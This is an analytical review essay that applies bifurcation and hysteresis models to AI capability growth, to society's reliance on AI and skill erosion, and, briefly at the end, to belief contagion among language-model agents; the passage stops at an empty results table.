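The chain reaction has a real threshold, but it is not a fold. Suppose an outside source adds S neutrons per generation and each neutron releases k more. When k is below 1, the population settles at S/(1 − k), which is 10S at k = 0.9 and 100S at k = 0.99. This equilibrium grows without limit as k approaches 1, but it never merges with an unstable one. If an operator lowers k again, the reaction dies down, so there is no hysteresis. The comparison with chimpanzees can't show hysteresis either, for the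 same reason that separately trained models can't.

### A climate equation applied to AI

Shen (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Single- and Double-Fold Tipping*, does use a fold. The model's state variable X is capability, and it follows

dX/dt = F − aX(1 − pX)(1 − qX), with p greater than q.

F stands for outside drivers of progress such as computing power, data and investment. Multiplying out the brackets gives a term −aX for the difficulties that hold AI back, a positive term in X² for feedback, and a negative term in X³ for limits to growth.

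If q is zero, the X³ term vanishes and the equation is the normal form of the fold in other units. In Shen's example, F rises steadily until the stable state disappears at F = 8, after about 267 time units. The delay formula for a moving parameter gives about 44 more units before capability reaches infinity. If q is positive, however small, capability levels off. With Shen's values for this case (a = 0.4, p = 2/3 and q = 1/3), capability jumps from about 0.63 to 3.2 when F reaches 0.115. Shen concludes that the infinity comes from the simplified quadratic equation and is not a general feature of tipping.

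That conclusion is sound, but we can't use the model to determine whether AI has a fold. Shen reinterprets X, which originally stood for a change in temperature, as an "idealized" measure of capability, and doesn't fit any part of the model to data on AI.

The equation also assumes much of what we want to find out. At F = 0 it has two stable states, X = 0 and X = 1/q, so a highly capable AI would stay highly capable without any outside investment. The fold at which capability would drop back is at F = −0.115 in the example, and at a negative F for every permitted p and q. Since investment and computing power can't be negative, the form of the equation guarantees that the jump is one-way.

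The low state is just as doubtful. Because of the term −aX, capability shrinks when the outside drivers stop, and in the example it would halve in less than two time units. Real difficulties slow progress but don't usually undo it, since trained models and published methods still exist after the spending stops.

### Thresholds and extreme losses

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, asks how large the damage might be if a randomly varying parameter crossed a threshold. The loss is zero until the threshold is crossed, and then depends on the system's new state. Perrier argues that the probability of a very large loss is therefore essentially the probability of crossing the threshold. The distribution of losses would be heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme losses would be much more likely than under a bell curve.

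The argument assumes that the new state lies infinitely far away just past the threshold and comes closer as α rises further. Suppose the loss is 1/(α − threshold) and α has a probability density of 0.1 near the threshold. A loss above 100 then has a probability of 0.001, and a loss above 1,000 has a probability of 0.0001. A loss ten times larger is only ten times less likely, which is a very heavy tail.

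An ordinary fold behaves differently. In Perrier's example, the new state grows as the square root of the distance past the threshold, so it is smallest just past the threshold. Extreme losses would then require extreme values of α. In systems like the lake, the size of the jump depends on where the next stable state is, and the losses cluster around one value.

The practical advice still holds despite this objection. If a dangerous threshold exists, it makes sense to keep the parameter far enough below it that random variation is unlikely to carry it across. But nobody can do this without knowing what the parameter α is, and Perrier leaves that open, suggesting candidates as different as computing power and the strength of malicious attacks.

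### A threshold without a fold

In a fold, a system jumps because the stable equilibrium it was at disappears. AI capability has been growing, so it is not at an equilibrium, but its growth rate could have one.

Let A be capability and g its growth rate. In a standard economic model of research,

g = R^λ / A^β,

where R is research input, including researchers, AI systems that do research, and computing power. The exponent λ measures how much extra input speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as capability rises. Suppose R grows at a rate n for outside reasons, such as hiring, plus κg because better AI does more of the research. Then g rises in proportion to λ(n + κg) and falls in proportion to βg, which gives

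dg/dt = g[λn − (β − λκ)g].

The growth rate therefore settles at

g = λn/(β − λκ).

With λ = β = 1 and n = 0.5 per year, the growth rate settles at 0.5 without feedback, at 1 if κ is 0.5, and at 5 if κ is 0.9. This equilibrium goes to infinity as λκ approaches β. The formula is the same as for neutrons, with λκ/β as the loop gain. If κ is 1.1, there is no positive equilibrium, and a growth rate that starts at 0.5 reaches infinity in 4.8 years.

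To see why this threshold is not a fold, consider 1/g, which is proportional to the time capability takes to double. It follows

d(1/g)/dt = (β − λκ) − λn(1/g).

This equation is linear, so it has exactly one equilibrium for each set of conditions, but a fold needs two. At the threshold, the equilibrium doubling time passes through zero. If κ falls back below the threshold before growth has run away completely, g settles down again.

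The equation also implies no critical slowing down. After a small disturbance, g recovers at the rate λn however strong the feedback is, so the usual warning signals would not appear even just before the threshold.

### What would add a fold

The equation gains a fold if the feedback itself gets stronger when progress is faster. For example, suppose that λ = β = 1 and

κ = 0.95g²/(1 + g²),

so that the feedback is weak when g is small and approaches 0.95 when g is large. The growth rate then jumps from about 1.1 to about 8.3 when n rises past 0.53, and it falls back only when n drops below 0.42. If time is in years, capability goes from tripling each year to growing about 4,000-fold.

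This equation is an illustration, not an estimate. Its behaviour is very sensitive to the maximum feedback, as the table shows.

| Maximum of κ | Jump when n rises to | Growth rate before and after | Return when n falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | no jump | changes smoothly | same path back |
| 0.90 | 0.566 | 1.4 and 2.8 | 0.559 |
| 0.95 | 0.528 | 1.1 and 8.3 | 0.424 |
| 1.05 | 0.477 | 0.9 and no limit | no return once g exceeds about 4.5 |

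Two folds exist only if the maximum lies between about 0.89 and 1. Below that range, growth responds smoothly to n. Above it, only one fold remains, and once n passes it the growth rate increases without limit, as in Shen's quadratic model.

For a fold to exist, an extra percentage point of growth in capability must, over some range, bring more than β/λ extra percentage points of growth in research input. Someone could measure this response. In the example with a maximum of 0.95, β/λ is 1 and the response peaks at 1.07, which is barely enough.

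Investment might respond in this way, since rapid progress attracts money that pays for more research. Growing revenue also gives AI companies more money for computing power. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised 8-fold rate in 2026.

But Todd also gives a simpler explanation for the rising rate. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share increases. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold each year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

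Customers may also be paying for what AI can do rather than how fast it is improving. In that case κ depends on the level of capability and rises gradually as AI improves. That rise could push the growth rate past the threshold at λκ = β, but it would not create a fold. Some economic models of investment have several steady states, but showing that AI research has them too would require data on how investment reacts to the pace of progress.

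Even with a fold, the jump might not be sudden. If n in the example is 0.60, well above the threshold, g still takes about 18 years to climb from 1 to 8, because research input has to build up before growth can speed up. Conditions in AI change much faster than that, so AI may lack the separation of timescales that makes folds useful elsewhere.

### Can growth really run to infinity?

Growth in the economic model can run away even with an ordinary amount of feedback. If AI does all the research, total research labour is computing power multiplied by how efficiently AI uses it. If A is this efficiency, κ is exactly 1, and growth runs away if λ exceeds β. Toby Ord of Oxford University, who analysed such models in 2026, points out that they describe an explosion of efficiency, not of intelligence.

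Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. If dA/dt = A², capability does reach infinity in a finite time, as in the normal form. If dA/dt = A·ln A, the logarithm of capability grows exponentially, so capability eventually overtakes every exponential curve but is finite at every date.

Differential equations treat improvement as continuous, but a company has to design, train and test one AI system before that system can help build the next. Ord calls the time taken by each round of this feedback loop the generation time. If the generation time is fixed, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, so capability stays finite however much each round adds. Capability can become infinite in a finite period only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit.

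The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If computers do the research that makes computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then take only four years in total.

Now suppose no round can take less than a month. The doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, then one month each. Speed then grows about 4,000-fold a year, the same rate as in the upper state of the fold example. Ord considers this kind of path quite plausible, with growth that is exponential at human speed, then accelerates, then becomes exponential again at machine speed. A graph of the growth rate would show two plateaus with a climb between them, but no stable state would have disappeared.

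Ord's analysis makes infinite growth look unlikely. As Ord acknowledges, it is much less reassuring about safety, because even a tenfold speed-up would produce a decade's worth of progress each year.

It also limits what anyone can learn from recent data. Whether growth reaches infinity in a finite time depends on how the feedback behaves at every future level of capability, and measurements over a limited range can't establish that. For example, monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% is faster than exponential, but if the pattern continued, capability would still be finite at every future date.

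### What the trends show

The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. According to METR (2026), the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that for models released up to March 2025, an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date.

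Progress has since sped up, with time horizons growing about tenfold a year by early 2026 (doubling about every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold a year before 2024. Their exponential growth rate has thus risen from about 1.2 to about 2.3 per year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues later added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

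The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

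The time horizon may not be the right A for the growth equation. Ord compares it to the average time between failures, which can become infinite without infinite intelligence. Suppose a model's chance of failing starts at 10% per hour of work and falls by one percentage point each month. Its time horizon rises from about 7 hours to 14 after five months and 69 after nine, and is infinite after ten. The time horizon becomes infinite even though the model has only stopped making mistakes on one kind of task.

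The measure is also skewed towards work that a computer can check. The research group Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Choosing what to investigate is part of research, so it also affects κ. If AI speeds up the coding but not the choosing, the feedback may stay well below the threshold.

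Data from inside AI companies supports the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

The most direct evidence on the feedback comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and estimated that its models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found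 most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

A lasting speed-up is stronger evidence of feedback than a brief one. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. The growth equation gives the same result. With n = 0.5 and λ = β = 1, if AI doubles research input once and then improves it no further, the growth rate doubles from 0.5 to 1 but falls to 0.72 after a year and 0.61 after two.

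Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single step up in capability, with the same pace of progress before and after it, could explain the public models alone. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes a lasting change of pace the better explanation.

Even so, we can't tell from a doubled pace how close the threshold is. In the same example, if g has settled at 1, κ is 0.5 and the feedback is only halfway to the threshold. But if κ rose suddenly a year ago and g has been climbing from 0.5 to 1 ever since, κ would have to be about 1.27, which is past the threshold, and growth would run away about two years later.

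### How a fold would look in the data

If the growth rate had a fold, it would stay on a plateau while research input accelerated, then climb to a much higher plateau with hardly any further change in outside conditions. Before the climb, it would show critical slowing down, meaning it would recover more and more slowly from small disturbances. In a smooth acceleration, the growth rate would rise along with research input and the strength of the feedback. If the feedback were approaching the threshold without a fold, doubling times would keep shrinking and recovery would not slow down.

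The change from 7 months to 3.6 months is consistent with all of these. Major models appear too rarely for anyone to measure how quickly the growth rate recovers from a disturbance. Ord's floor on the generation time could also produce two plateaus without a fold.

A better test would be to see what happens when outside input slows down. In the illustrative equation, suppose n rises to 0.60, the growth rate settles, and n then falls to 0.50. With a maximum feedback of 0.95, the growth rate stays high, at about 7.5. With a maximum of 0.80, the growth rate returns to about 0.66, the value it had when n was 0.50 on the way up. A long chip shortage or a legal limit on computing power could test this in AI, but the slowdown would have to last several years before we could tell hysteresis from lag.

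## Could society's reliance on AI tip and then resist reversal?

Society's reliance on AI could tip and then resist reversal if using AI wears away the skills people need to work without it, making them rely on it more. In several models from 2026, this feedback creates two stable states, one where few people use AI and most are skilled, and another where nearly everyone uses AI and hardly anyone could manage without it. Experiments show that people can do worse on their own after using AI, but nobody has measured whether the feedback is strong enough to produce two stable states outside a model.

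The share of people who use AI suits this kind of analysis better than capability does, because a share can't exceed 100% and so can settle at an equilibrium.

### A loop between skill and use

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) describes a population in which each person does some task, such as writing or programming, either alone or with AI. Someone who works alone earns b_h·s, where s is that person's skill. An AI user earns b_a − cx, where b_a is the benefit of AI and x is the share of people who use it. The term cx represents crowding, because AI-assisted work tends to look alike and is worth less when many people produce it.

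Practice raises the skill of people who work without AI towards 1, and reliance on AI lowers skill towards a floor, η. People tend to copy those who earn more, and occasionally switch at random, at a rate m. AI use reduces skill, and skill makes AI less attractive. Because both links are negative, the feedback loop is positive, like the one between plants and murky water in a lake.

Suppose first that everyone's skill is close to the population's average, s. The share of AI users then follows

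dx/dt = x(1 − x)(b_a − cx − b_h·s) + m(1 − 2x).

The factor x(1 − x) appears because people can copy a different way of working only if both kinds of worker exist. Once skills have settled, the average is s = 1 − (1 − η)x. Putting this into the bracket turns it into b_a − b_h + Γx, where

Γ = b_h(1 − η) − c.

Γ is the net strength of the feedback, which is the effect of lost skill minus the effect of crowding. Setting dx/dt to zero, dividing by x(1 − x) and solving for b_a gives every equilibrium:

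b_a = b_h − Γx − m(1/x − 1/(1 − x)).

A fold occurs where this curve turns back, so that its slope in x is zero:

Γ = m(1/x² + 1/(1 − x)²).

The right-hand side is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 8m. If Γ is below 8m, the curve never turns back and each value of the benefit has one equilibrium. If Γ is above 8m, there are two folds with a bistable range between them. Positive feedback alone is again not enough to produce folds, because it has to outweigh both crowding and random switching.

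Frigerio and colleagues use b_h = 1, c = 0.25, η = 0 and m = 0.002, so Γ = 0.75, far above the required 0.016. The table gives the share of people using AI at each equilibrium.

| Benefit of AI, b_a | Low-use state | Dividing point | High-use state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.3% | none | none |
| 0.60 | 0.5% | 53% | 99.4% |
| 0.90 | 2.4% | 11% | 99.7% |
| 0.95 | none | none | 99.7% |

The low-use state disappears at a benefit of 0.925, when only about 5% of people use AI. Nearly everyone then adopts it, and average skill falls from 0.95 to almost zero. People would go back to working alone only if the benefit then fell by about 65%, to 0.325, where the high-use state disappears.

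The loop disappears if people who rely on AI keep at least 73% of their skill, or if the strength of crowding reaches 0.984. These limits assume that crowding grows in proportion to x. If it grows faster, the population can tip from working alone to partial use of AI, even when Γ is zero.

AI's benefit has been rising, and the return threshold matters only if that benefit falls, for example because of higher prices, legal restrictions or a loss of trust. Until it falls, a population that has tipped looks just like one that has moved up a steep but reversible curve.

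### Skilled holdouts narrow the loop

The assumption that everyone has average skill makes the loop too wide. People who currently work alone have usually been practising, so they are more skilled than average and have less reason to switch. Frigerio and colleagues measure this with a ratio, ρ, which is the rate at which skills adapt divided by the rate at which people change how they work. The gap in skill between the two groups settles at (1 − η)ρ/(1 + ρ), and the net feedback falls to

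Γ_eff = b_h(1 − η)/(1 + ρ) − c.

At ρ = 1, it falls from 0.75 to 0.25, and the folds move to about 0.96 and 0.79. AI would then have to lose about 18% of its benefit, rather than 65%, for people to return. The researchers checked this by simulating 4,000 individuals, raising the benefit in steps and then lowering it. They held each step hundreds of times longer than skills took to adapt, so lag can't explain the hysteresis loop that remained.

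The loop closes when ρ reaches about 2.8. If an unpractised skill has a half-life of one month, that means people keep each choice for about four months. When people switch often, everyone's skill stays near the average and the loop stays wide.

Long-lasting choices have their own drawback, because they can split the population into experts and people who can do little without AI. A population split this way can have the same average skill and the same share of AI users as one made up of moderately skilled people.

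Making AI's output more varied weakens crowding, which otherwise limits the use of AI. When c falls from 0.25 to 0.10 at ρ = 1, the upper fold moves only from 0.96 to 0.95, but the lower one drops from 0.79 to 0.65. More varied output therefore does little to start mass adoption but makes it considerably harder to reverse.

### What decides whether people can go back

After a population has tipped into relying on AI, reversal has to start with someone who stops using it despite having lost the skill to work alone. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, works out when such a person can start a wider return to working alone. In this closely related model, working alone has payoff s and using AI has payoff b. The simplest version has no crowding and no random switching.

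AI spreads among experts, whose skill is 1, when b exceeds 1. For the return, consider a single holdout who stops using AI with no skill left, relearns at a rate λ, and gives up at a rate k. If payoffs influence people only weakly, k is constant, and the holdout's skill, averaged over the time spent holding out, is

λ/(λ + k) = ρ/(1 + ρ), with ρ = λ/k.

If this average exceeds b, each holdout wins over more than one AI user before giving up, and the return spreads like a chain reaction. At ρ = 0.4, the threshold is 0.29. It rises to 0.32 in Lambiotte's main case, where payoffs influence people more strongly, and to 0.49 if relearning is twice as fast.

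The speed at which skill erodes moves the dividing point between the two thresholds. At b = 0.6, that point is at 71% of people using AI if skill erodes half as fast as people relearn it, and at 48% if it erodes twice as fast. The thresholds themselves don't change, because the holdout starts from zero however fast skill erodes.

Lambiotte therefore expects that AI tools that slow the loss of skill by keeping users mentally engaged would leave the return threshold unchanged. Frigerio and colleagues expect tools that preserve practice to weaken the loop and possibly remove it. The predictions differ because users in Lambiotte's model eventually lose all their skill, however slowly, whereas a higher floor in Frigerio and colleagues' model means that users always keep some. So it matters whether a well-designed tool limits the loss of skill or only delays it, and a short experiment could not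 distinguish the two.

Neither threshold in Lambiotte's simplest version is a fold. The state without AI exists at every b, because if nobody uses AI, there are no users to copy. At b = 1 an unstable mixed state meets the state without AI, which then becomes unstable. This is a transcritical bifurcation. Unlike the dwindling population used earlier to illustrate this bifurcation, the population here still jumps, because the only stable state left is the one in which everyone uses AI.

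A little random behaviour turns both crossings into folds. If people ignore others and choose at random 2% of the time, the low-use state ends at a fold at b = 0.82 and the high-use state at a fold at b = 0.48. The same happens in the equation of Frigerio and colleagues, where random switching lowers the upper threshold from 1 by roughly 2√(mΓ). The type of bifurcation in a model of reliance therefore depends on whether anyone ever tries something new, and people obviously do.

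Lambiotte also simulated a temporary advantage, such as a period of low prices. The benefit rose from 0.6 to 1.2 and then returned to 0.6, where both states are stable. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, an advantage lasting 15 weeks had no lasting effect in any of 20 runs. After 16 weeks, 30% of the runs stayed at high use, and after 17 weeks all of them did. This is another case of overshoot, with a time limit of about four months. The limit is shorter when erosion is faster, falling from 37 weeks at the slowest rate tested to 11 weeks at the fastest.

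When the benefit changed more gradually, the population lagged behind. The benefit, b, rose from 0.1 to 1.2 over about two years and later fell at the same speed. Half the population had switched when b reached 1.11 on the way up, and half had switched back when it reached 0.19 on the way down. The folds are only 0.34 apart, but an observer would have seen thresholds 0.92 apart. AI has improved quickly, so real data on its adoption would probably exaggerate any hysteresis similarly.

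Averages can also be misleading about which state a population will reach. Lambiotte started several populations with 70% of people using AI and an average skill of 0.6. Populations gave up AI if a large share of the non-users were skilled, but ended with everyone using AI if AI users held most of the skill. A unit of skill contributed about three times as much towards a population giving up AI when a non-user had it, because an AI user's skill keeps eroding.

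### Different equations, different ways back

Other models start from the same idea but disagree about what better or worse AI would do. In *The enrichment paradox* (2026), Park, Kim and Han let K stand for AI's capability, with 1 equal to a human expert. People delegate more of their work whenever

γ(K − H) + δD

is positive, where H is human capability, D is the share of work people already delegate, and δ is the strength of social pressure. Among experts who delegate nothing, H is 1 and D is 0, so the expression changes sign at K = 1. The equations have a transcritical bifurcation there.

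The paper's headline threshold is lower, at about K = 0.85, and comes from simulations with random disturbances. In these simulations, average human capability was 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. Park and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to noise-induced tipping, so it would shift with the strength of the disturbances and is not a fixed limit for AI.

The model's irreversibility comes from its assumptions. For people with no skill who delegate everything, the expression above equals γK + δ, which is positive even when K is zero. Social pressure alone would therefore keep them delegating to an AI that could do nothing.

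Park and colleagues fitted the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries from 2003 to 2022, using internet adoption in place of AI use. The model fitted well with few parameters, but the average score in richer countries fell by only 5.6%, which is too small a decline to show whether a collapse would follow. GPT-4 had already passed the threshold in March 2023, with a score of 0.86 under the paper's conversion of test results.

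*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) describes a learner with two stable states. In one, the learner is fully skilled and delegates nothing, and in the other, the learner has no skill and delegates everything. Both states exist at every level of AI skill between 0 and 1, so better AI only moves the boundary between their basins.

With the paper's default settings, a learner exactly as skilled as the AI ends up dependent if the share of tasks delegated at the start exceeds

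(1 − θ)/(1 + θ),

where θ is the AI's skill. That is 33% for an AI with a skill of 0.5 and only 5% for one with a skill of 0.9. Better AI can thus make a person easier to tip without any fold. Huang and Vishnoi also show that delegation can improve a learner's results at first and make them worse in the long run than if the learner had never used AI.

| Model | What changes slowly | Low-use state ends | High-use state ends |
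|---|---|---|---|
| Frigerio and colleagues, average skill | Benefit of AI | Fold at 0.925 | Fold at 0.325 |
| Frigerio and colleagues, individual skill (ρ = 1) | Benefit of AI | Fold at 0.96 | Fold at 0.79 |
| Lambiotte, no random choices | Benefit of AI | Crossing at 1 | Crossing at 0.32 |
| Lambiotte, 2% random choices | Benefit of AI | Fold at 0.82 | Fold at 0.48 |
| Park and colleagues, without noise | Capability of AI | Crossing at 1 | Never |
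| Huang and Vishnoi | Skill of AI | Never | Never |

The last column varies most because each model makes a different assumption about what people do once they have lost their skills, and there is hardly any evidence on that.

Social contagion can also produce two stable states. In *Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus*, Solé, Ruffini and colleagues (2026) treat AI use as an infection that people catch from one another and can recover from, unless they become persistently dependent. In their model, transmission, recovery and collective reinforcement together produce tipping points and lock-in.

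A simple epidemic equation, not taken from their paper, illustrates why reinforcement matters:

dx/dt = (a + qx)x(1 − x) − x.

Here a is how readily one user recruits another, q is how much existing use strengthens recruitment, and the last term is the rate at which people stop using AI. With contagion alone (q = 0), there is a threshold but no hysteresis. Use begins to spread when a rises above 1, grows gradually from there, and dies out if a falls back below 1. With q = 3 there is hysteresis, because use jumps from almost nothing to 67% when a rises above 1 but collapses only when a falls to 0.46.

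Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, model the ability to reason about new problems separately from accumulated knowledge. When reasoning contributes too little to knowledge, the stable state with positive levels of both disappears in a saddle-node bifurcation. With different settings, reasoning and knowledge rise and fall in a lasting cycle. Jolakoski and colleagues call irreversible decline caused by AI a modelling hypothesis and an open empirical question.

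Most of these models hold the quality of AI constant or treat it as an outside condition. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adds training-data quality and AI capability as variables, since companies retrain AI partly on what people write with it. This makes a second loop possible, in which less skilled people produce worse data, which produces worse AI.

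### Stalled adoption and lasting investment

Society can also settle into a stable state in which people use AI too little. Ercole (2026), in *The partial adoption trap*, considers software that writes up doctors' consultations. A doctor can use it just to save typing, or can reorganise appointments around it to see more patients. Reorganising is worthwhile only if enough colleagues do it too, because otherwise the booking system and support staff still follow the old schedule.

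Suppose a doctor who uses AI only to save typing contributes a fifth as much to the new way of working as one who reorganises their work around it, and the shared benefit appears fairly suddenly at 60% of full adoption. About half the doctors must then reorganise before it is worthwhile for the rest to do the same. Below that share, doctors drift back to only saving typing, although everyone might be better off if they all reorganised.

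Ercole also assumes that the cost of reorganising falls while adoption is above the threshold and never rises again, because clinics forget their old routines. A failed trial would therefore make the next attempt easier, but only if adoption had crossed the threshold, even briefly. The model isn't fitted to data from any clinics.

Investment in AI may also have several stable states. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), Caballero argues that AI capital shifts income towards wealthy owners, who save much of it. The extra saving lowers interest rates, which helps sustain a large stock of AI capital. Rational pricing of AI companies would not move the economy from the low-capital state to the high-capital one, but a period of excessive optimism could.

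According to Caballero, the economy returns to the low state if the optimism ends before the stock of capital crosses a threshold. If it ends later, share prices fall but the capital stays in place. The period of optimism resembles Lambiotte's period of low prices, except that the lasting change is in data centres and machinery instead of people's skills. Caballero's high-capital state is not necessarily a trap, since workers earn higher wages in it. A loss of confidence could still push the economy out of that state, and the state could cease to exist if capital becomes obsolete too quickly.

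A fold in the growth rate of AI capability would require investment to respond to the pace of AI progress. Caballero's feedback works through wealth and saving, so it isn't evidence of that response.

### How much skill do people lose?

The best-known experiment on AI and learning took place in a Turkish high school, where Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned classes to practise mathematics with or without AI. Park and colleagues report that the experiment ran for four 90-minute sessions, and that students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower than the comparison group on exams taken without it. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers showed no such deficit.

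Random assignment makes this good evidence that the AI caused the difference. But the students were learning new material, so they may have gained less skill without losing any they already had. Lambiotte points out that studies of earlier technologies mostly measured reduced learning and seldom the loss of existing skills, and that the two have different effects on whether people can go back to doing without the technology.

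Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied existing skills in 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards, a relative fall of 21%. The study wasn't randomized, so a change in workload or patient mix could explain part of the fall.

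Liu and colleagues ran randomised experiments on mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. According to Frigerio and colleagues, participants performed better with AI and, in some cases, worse afterwards without it. They add that such findings do not establish lasting losses of skill.

The students who received hints had no deficit to recover from, so their results show that a different design can prevent the harm, but not that people regain a skill after losing it. These results are sometimes taken as evidence about recovery, though, and Park and colleagues describe the students as having "recovered fully".

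The closest thing to a test of whether people regain skills after they stop relying on AI is a study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, described by Jolakoski and colleagues. In three sessions over four months, 54 adults wrote essays with an AI model, a search engine or no aid. Those who used the AI model were worse at recalling quotations from their essays. Afterwards, 18 volunteers switched conditions for one more session, but a single session with so few people can't show how fast a skill comes back.

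These studies address one link of the loop, from using AI to having less skill. There is much weaker evidence for the other link, from having less skill to using more AI. Frigerio and colleagues cite an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which AI improved the stories of less creative writers the most, so people with less skill may have more to gain from it. But the experiment didn't measure whether writers who lost skill then chose AI more often. The AI-assisted stories were also more alike, which supports the crowding term.

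The measured losses are also much smaller than those in the models, where long reliance on AI destroys skill completely. Suppose endoscopists never lost more than 21% of their skill, so that η is 0.79. Crowding is probably close to zero here, because finding an adenoma is worth the same however many doctors use AI. With m still at 0.002, Frigerio and colleagues' average-skill equation gives folds at about 0.96 and 0.83. Reliance would still have two stable states, but AI would have to lose only about 14% of its benefit for the doctors to return. With crowding of 0.25, as in the original example, there would be no hysteresis loop.

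This calculation treats the fall in detection as a permanent loss of skill, but doctors could lose more skill over several years, or regain what they lost within weeks of working without AI.

No study has measured whether skills return after people stop using AI, how long that takes, or how much AI use a skill can withstand. Researchers could give people AI for different lengths of time, take it away, and test them regularly for several months. They could then offer AI again at different prices to see whether people who had lost more skill were willing to pay more. The tests should include checking AI's work, since human oversight of AI depends on that skill.

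Frigerio and colleagues also suggest a cheaper test that needs only a survey of AI use and unaided skill. In their model, once the population has settled,

skill gap = variance of skill / [(1 − η)x(1 − x)].

If half of people use AI, the two groups differ by 0.2 and the variance is 0.04, then 1 − η is 0.8, so lasting reliance would destroy 80% of the skill. In the model, all differences in skill come from past use of AI. But real people differ for many other reasons, which raise the variance and would make AI look more damaging than it is.

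### Can groups of people tip at all?

The evidence that human groups can tip is stronger than the evidence that AI use makes them tip. In a 2018 experiment, Damon Centola and colleagues formed ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. In each round, two members saw the same picture and earned money if they gave it the same name. After a group had settled on one name, people working for the researchers began to push a different one. The whole group usually adopted the new name when these activists made up about a quarter of the group or more, but smaller minorities failed to change it.

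In the usual mathematical model of this game, as the committed minority grows, the state in which most people use the old name meets an unstable state and disappears. The experiment is consistent with this model, but it moved groups in only one direction, so it didn't measure the threshold for switching back. The threshold of a quarter is also specific to this game, and different payoffs would change it.

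The participants earned money only by matching each other, so the result applies best to uses of AI where people gain by doing what their colleagues do, such as Ercole's clinic with its shared booking system. It applies least to creative work, where people gain by doing something different from the crowd.

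## Could the behaviour of AI agents, or human control over them, tip?

Groups of AI agents can tip, at least in one small experiment, where agents came to share a belief under pressure and kept it after the pressure was completely removed. Human control over AI could also tip, but the only evidence is from mathematical models whose folds depend on assumptions that nobody has tested on a deployed system.

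### A belief that outlasts its cause

Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured how a language model with 3 billion weights responds to its peers. They gave the model a claim such as "Tomorrow it will be 22°C in Boston", told it how many of its ten peers had accepted the claim, and asked it to answer ADOPT or DECLINE. The probability of adoption rose along an S-shaped curve as more peers accepted the claim.

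This curve shifted with the plausibility of the claim, the reliability of the peers and the personality that the prompt gave the agent. For a plausible claim, the probability reached 50% with 3 expert peers, but took about 9.4 peers if the prompt described them as people who spread rumours. The effects of the three factors are nearly additive, so together they act much like a single control parameter.

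Hysteresis also requires that agents can lose a belief. The researchers therefore measured a retention curve by telling the model that it already held the belief and how many peers still did, then asking it to choose MAINTAIN or ABANDON. Agents surrounded by believers almost always kept the belief.

The researchers then put 30 agents on a network and made some of them permanent believers in a claim. They raised the share of permanent believers from 0 to 40% in steps and lowered it again, 15 times for each claim. The other agents started believing the claim once the share was high enough, and all of them kept believing it as the share fell, even when no permanent believers were left.

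The table gives the area between the two paths for the original experiment and for two repeats, one with a larger model (Mistral-7B) and one with claims about commuting times.

| Claim | Original | Larger model | Commuting times |
|---|---|---|---|
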